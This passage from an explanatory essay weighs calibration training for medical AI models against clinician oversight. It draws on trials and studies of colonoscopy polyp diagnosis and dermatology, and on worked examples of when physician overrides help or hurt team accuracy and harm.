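| Test | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | ECE, usual reward | ECE, calibration reward |
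|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani: questions using several documents | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani: mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee: mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee: mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee: mathematics, Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Llama's accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the gap between models A and B. But its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.80, so its confidence went from useless to fairly informative, and a team might still have gained from the change. Lee and Lee's own method, which also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning, brought Llama's accuracy back up to 56.7% and reduced its calibration error further, to 0.25.

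*Just how sure are you?* describes calibration training for two small models that answer questions about medical images. For one of them, MedGemma, average accuracy across three tests rose from 46.6% to 50.1%, and calibration error fell from 0.416 to 0.155. On the hardest test, however, it was right only 23% of the time and its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence did not help identify the right answers. *CARE* (2026), another method for medical images, was more accurate and better calibrated than the models it was compared with.

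A developer can also avoid any loss of accuracy by leaving the answering model unchanged and adding an auditor model. When Damani and colleagues tried this on the questions that draw on several documents, the calibration error was 0.07, nearly as low as with the new reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) found that a separate model for selecting answers let more of them through, with fewer errors, on one set of trivia questions, but it did not establish that this works reliably on other sets. A hospital should therefore rarely have to accept a much less accurate model to get better calibration, though it may have to pay for a second model.

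### When the model is much better than the clinician

The strongest objection to keeping clinicians sceptical is that their scepticism may do more harm than it prevents. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows how often each is right when they disagree.

| AI's accuracy | How often they disagree | How often the doctor is right when they disagree |
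|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 73% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 23% | 17% |
| 99% | 21% | 4% |

If an AI is right 99% of the time, about 24 of every 25 overrides by doctors would be mistakes. The real figures will differ because doctors and AI often find the same cases hard, but an override becomes less likely to be right as the AI improves.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians who use it. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

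The main evidence on human-AI teams in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Teams did better than humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams did not beat the AI alone. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92% by itself, compared with 76% for physicians who used it. Radiology is treated as an exception because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

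Part of the problem may be that doctors give good advice too little weight, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. The *JAMA* paper cites algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among experts, to reject a machine's advice even when told that it is more accurate. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes contradicting them, and that physicians don't know how to use advice that conflicts with their own view. Such doctors may benefit most from seeing when the AI is highly confident. Exaggerating that confidence helped online volunteers who trusted good advice too little, but it would make doubtful cases harder for doctors to spot.

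Most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Eric Topol, quoted by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, responded that the claim "remains unproven" in real medicine. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that better performance on a task need not lead to better health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. That trial tested AI as a support for clinicians, so it is equally a reason to doubt confident claims about clinicians working with AI.

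Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI-based care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. But their argument doesn't depend on their motives. Several of the models they cite, including GPT-4 and o3, are now old, so the gap between AI and unaided physicians on written cases has probably grown since.

### Polyps and skin lesions

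A randomised trial in Montreal tested the claim on patients having colonoscopies. Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence*, assigned 229 patients to diagnosis of small polyps by AI alone and 238 to diagnosis by an endoscopist who had seen the AI's answer. The final results appear in The Hospitalist's *'Automatic' CADx in Colonoscopy*:

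| | AI alone | Endoscopist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.2% | 72.1% |
| Agreement with laboratory-based advice on when to repeat the colonoscopy | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Share of "adenoma" diagnoses that were right | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Share of "not an adenoma" diagnoses that were right | 63.0% | 71.0% |

Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer. Accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but advice about the next colonoscopy did. In a commentary published with the results, Jeremy Glissen Brown of Duke University writes that endoscopists more often changed the AI's diagnosis wrongly and recommended returning too soon.

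This is better evidence than the written cases, because a confident AI seemed to do better without an endoscopist supervising it. But 37% of the polyps that AI alone classified as something other than adenomas were in fact adenomas, compared with 29% for the AI-assisted endoscopists. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review, notes that matching a comparator with modest accuracy doesn't show that a system is safe enough. Fujifilm funded the trial but had no role in its design or analysis.

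Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), from the same hospital, propose in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis* that a diagnosis made during the colonoscopy should replace the laboratory test only if the AI and the endoscopist agree. Disagreement would serve as a warning, and the laboratory would examine any polyps they disagreed on. This lets the endoscopist be sceptical without having the final say, but it can't catch errors that she and the AI share.

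Results were similar for PanDerm, a model trained on over two million skin images. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 41 clinicians classify pigmented lesions into seven types. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.80 when they saw the model's probabilities for the different types. The model alone scored 0.81, which was not significantly different from 0.80.

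On average, seeing the probabilities made clinicians nearly as accurate as the model, but not better than it. They may have corrected some of its errors and introduced about as many of their own. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 points and the most skilled gained 6, so a display that made all of them more doubtful would probably have harmed the least skilled most.

In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, 37 clinicians diagnosed photographs covering 128 skin conditions. Their answers scored 2.83 out of 4 on average without the model and 3.08 with it, while the model alone scored 3.6. Yan and colleagues describe the clinicians' selective use of the advice as balanced, but on these photographs it gave them only about a third of the improvement they could have gained by copying the model.

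### Unfamiliar patients, costly errors and lost skill

One reply is that a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on patients unlike those in its training data. Medical Economics reports that the *JAMA* paper itself cites studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. PanDerm's tests covered about 200 of more than 1,000 known skin conditions and included few rare genetic disorders.

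Suppose an AI is right for 97% of 900 familiar patients but only 60% of 100 unfamiliar ones, while a doctor is right for 85% of both groups. The AI alone makes 933 correct decisions. If the doctor takes over only the unfamiliar patients, the total rises to 958. But if she also wrongly rejects 3% of the AI's right answers for familiar patients, she loses 26 correct decisions, which cancels the gain of 25. This example therefore supports a tool that can recognise unfamiliar patients, but not general scepticism. However, models often fail to lower their confidence for unfamiliar patients.

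Another reply is that a less accurate team can still do less harm. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose clinicians are right on only 76% of model B's flagged cases. Team B then makes 54 errors and team A makes 45. Suppose each missed tear causes 100 units of harm and each other error causes 10:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tears | 9 | 4 |
| Other errors | 36 | 50 |
| Total harm | 1,260 | 900 |

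Team B is less accurate but does less harm, because model B's flags cover more of the tears. If the flags covered the harmless mix-ups instead, model B would be both less accurate and more harmful. A hospital would need to check which errors are flagged, and it may take years to collect enough missed tears to do so.

The last reply is that hospitals will still need skilled doctors if a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline, as Emanuel acknowledged to Southwick. Researchers have already found signs of declining skill among endoscopists who used AI, and the *JAMA* paper predicts that this decline will widen the gap between AI and physicians.

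The flags would also become less useful if clinicians lost skill. If their accuracy on model B's flagged cases fell from 82% to 75%, team B would make about 945 correct decisions instead of 955. With model A, clinicians would make only five fewer correct decisions even if they stopped catching errors altogether. However, model B leaves clinicians 150 cases in every 1,000 to decide for themselves, and this practice might slow their loss of skill.
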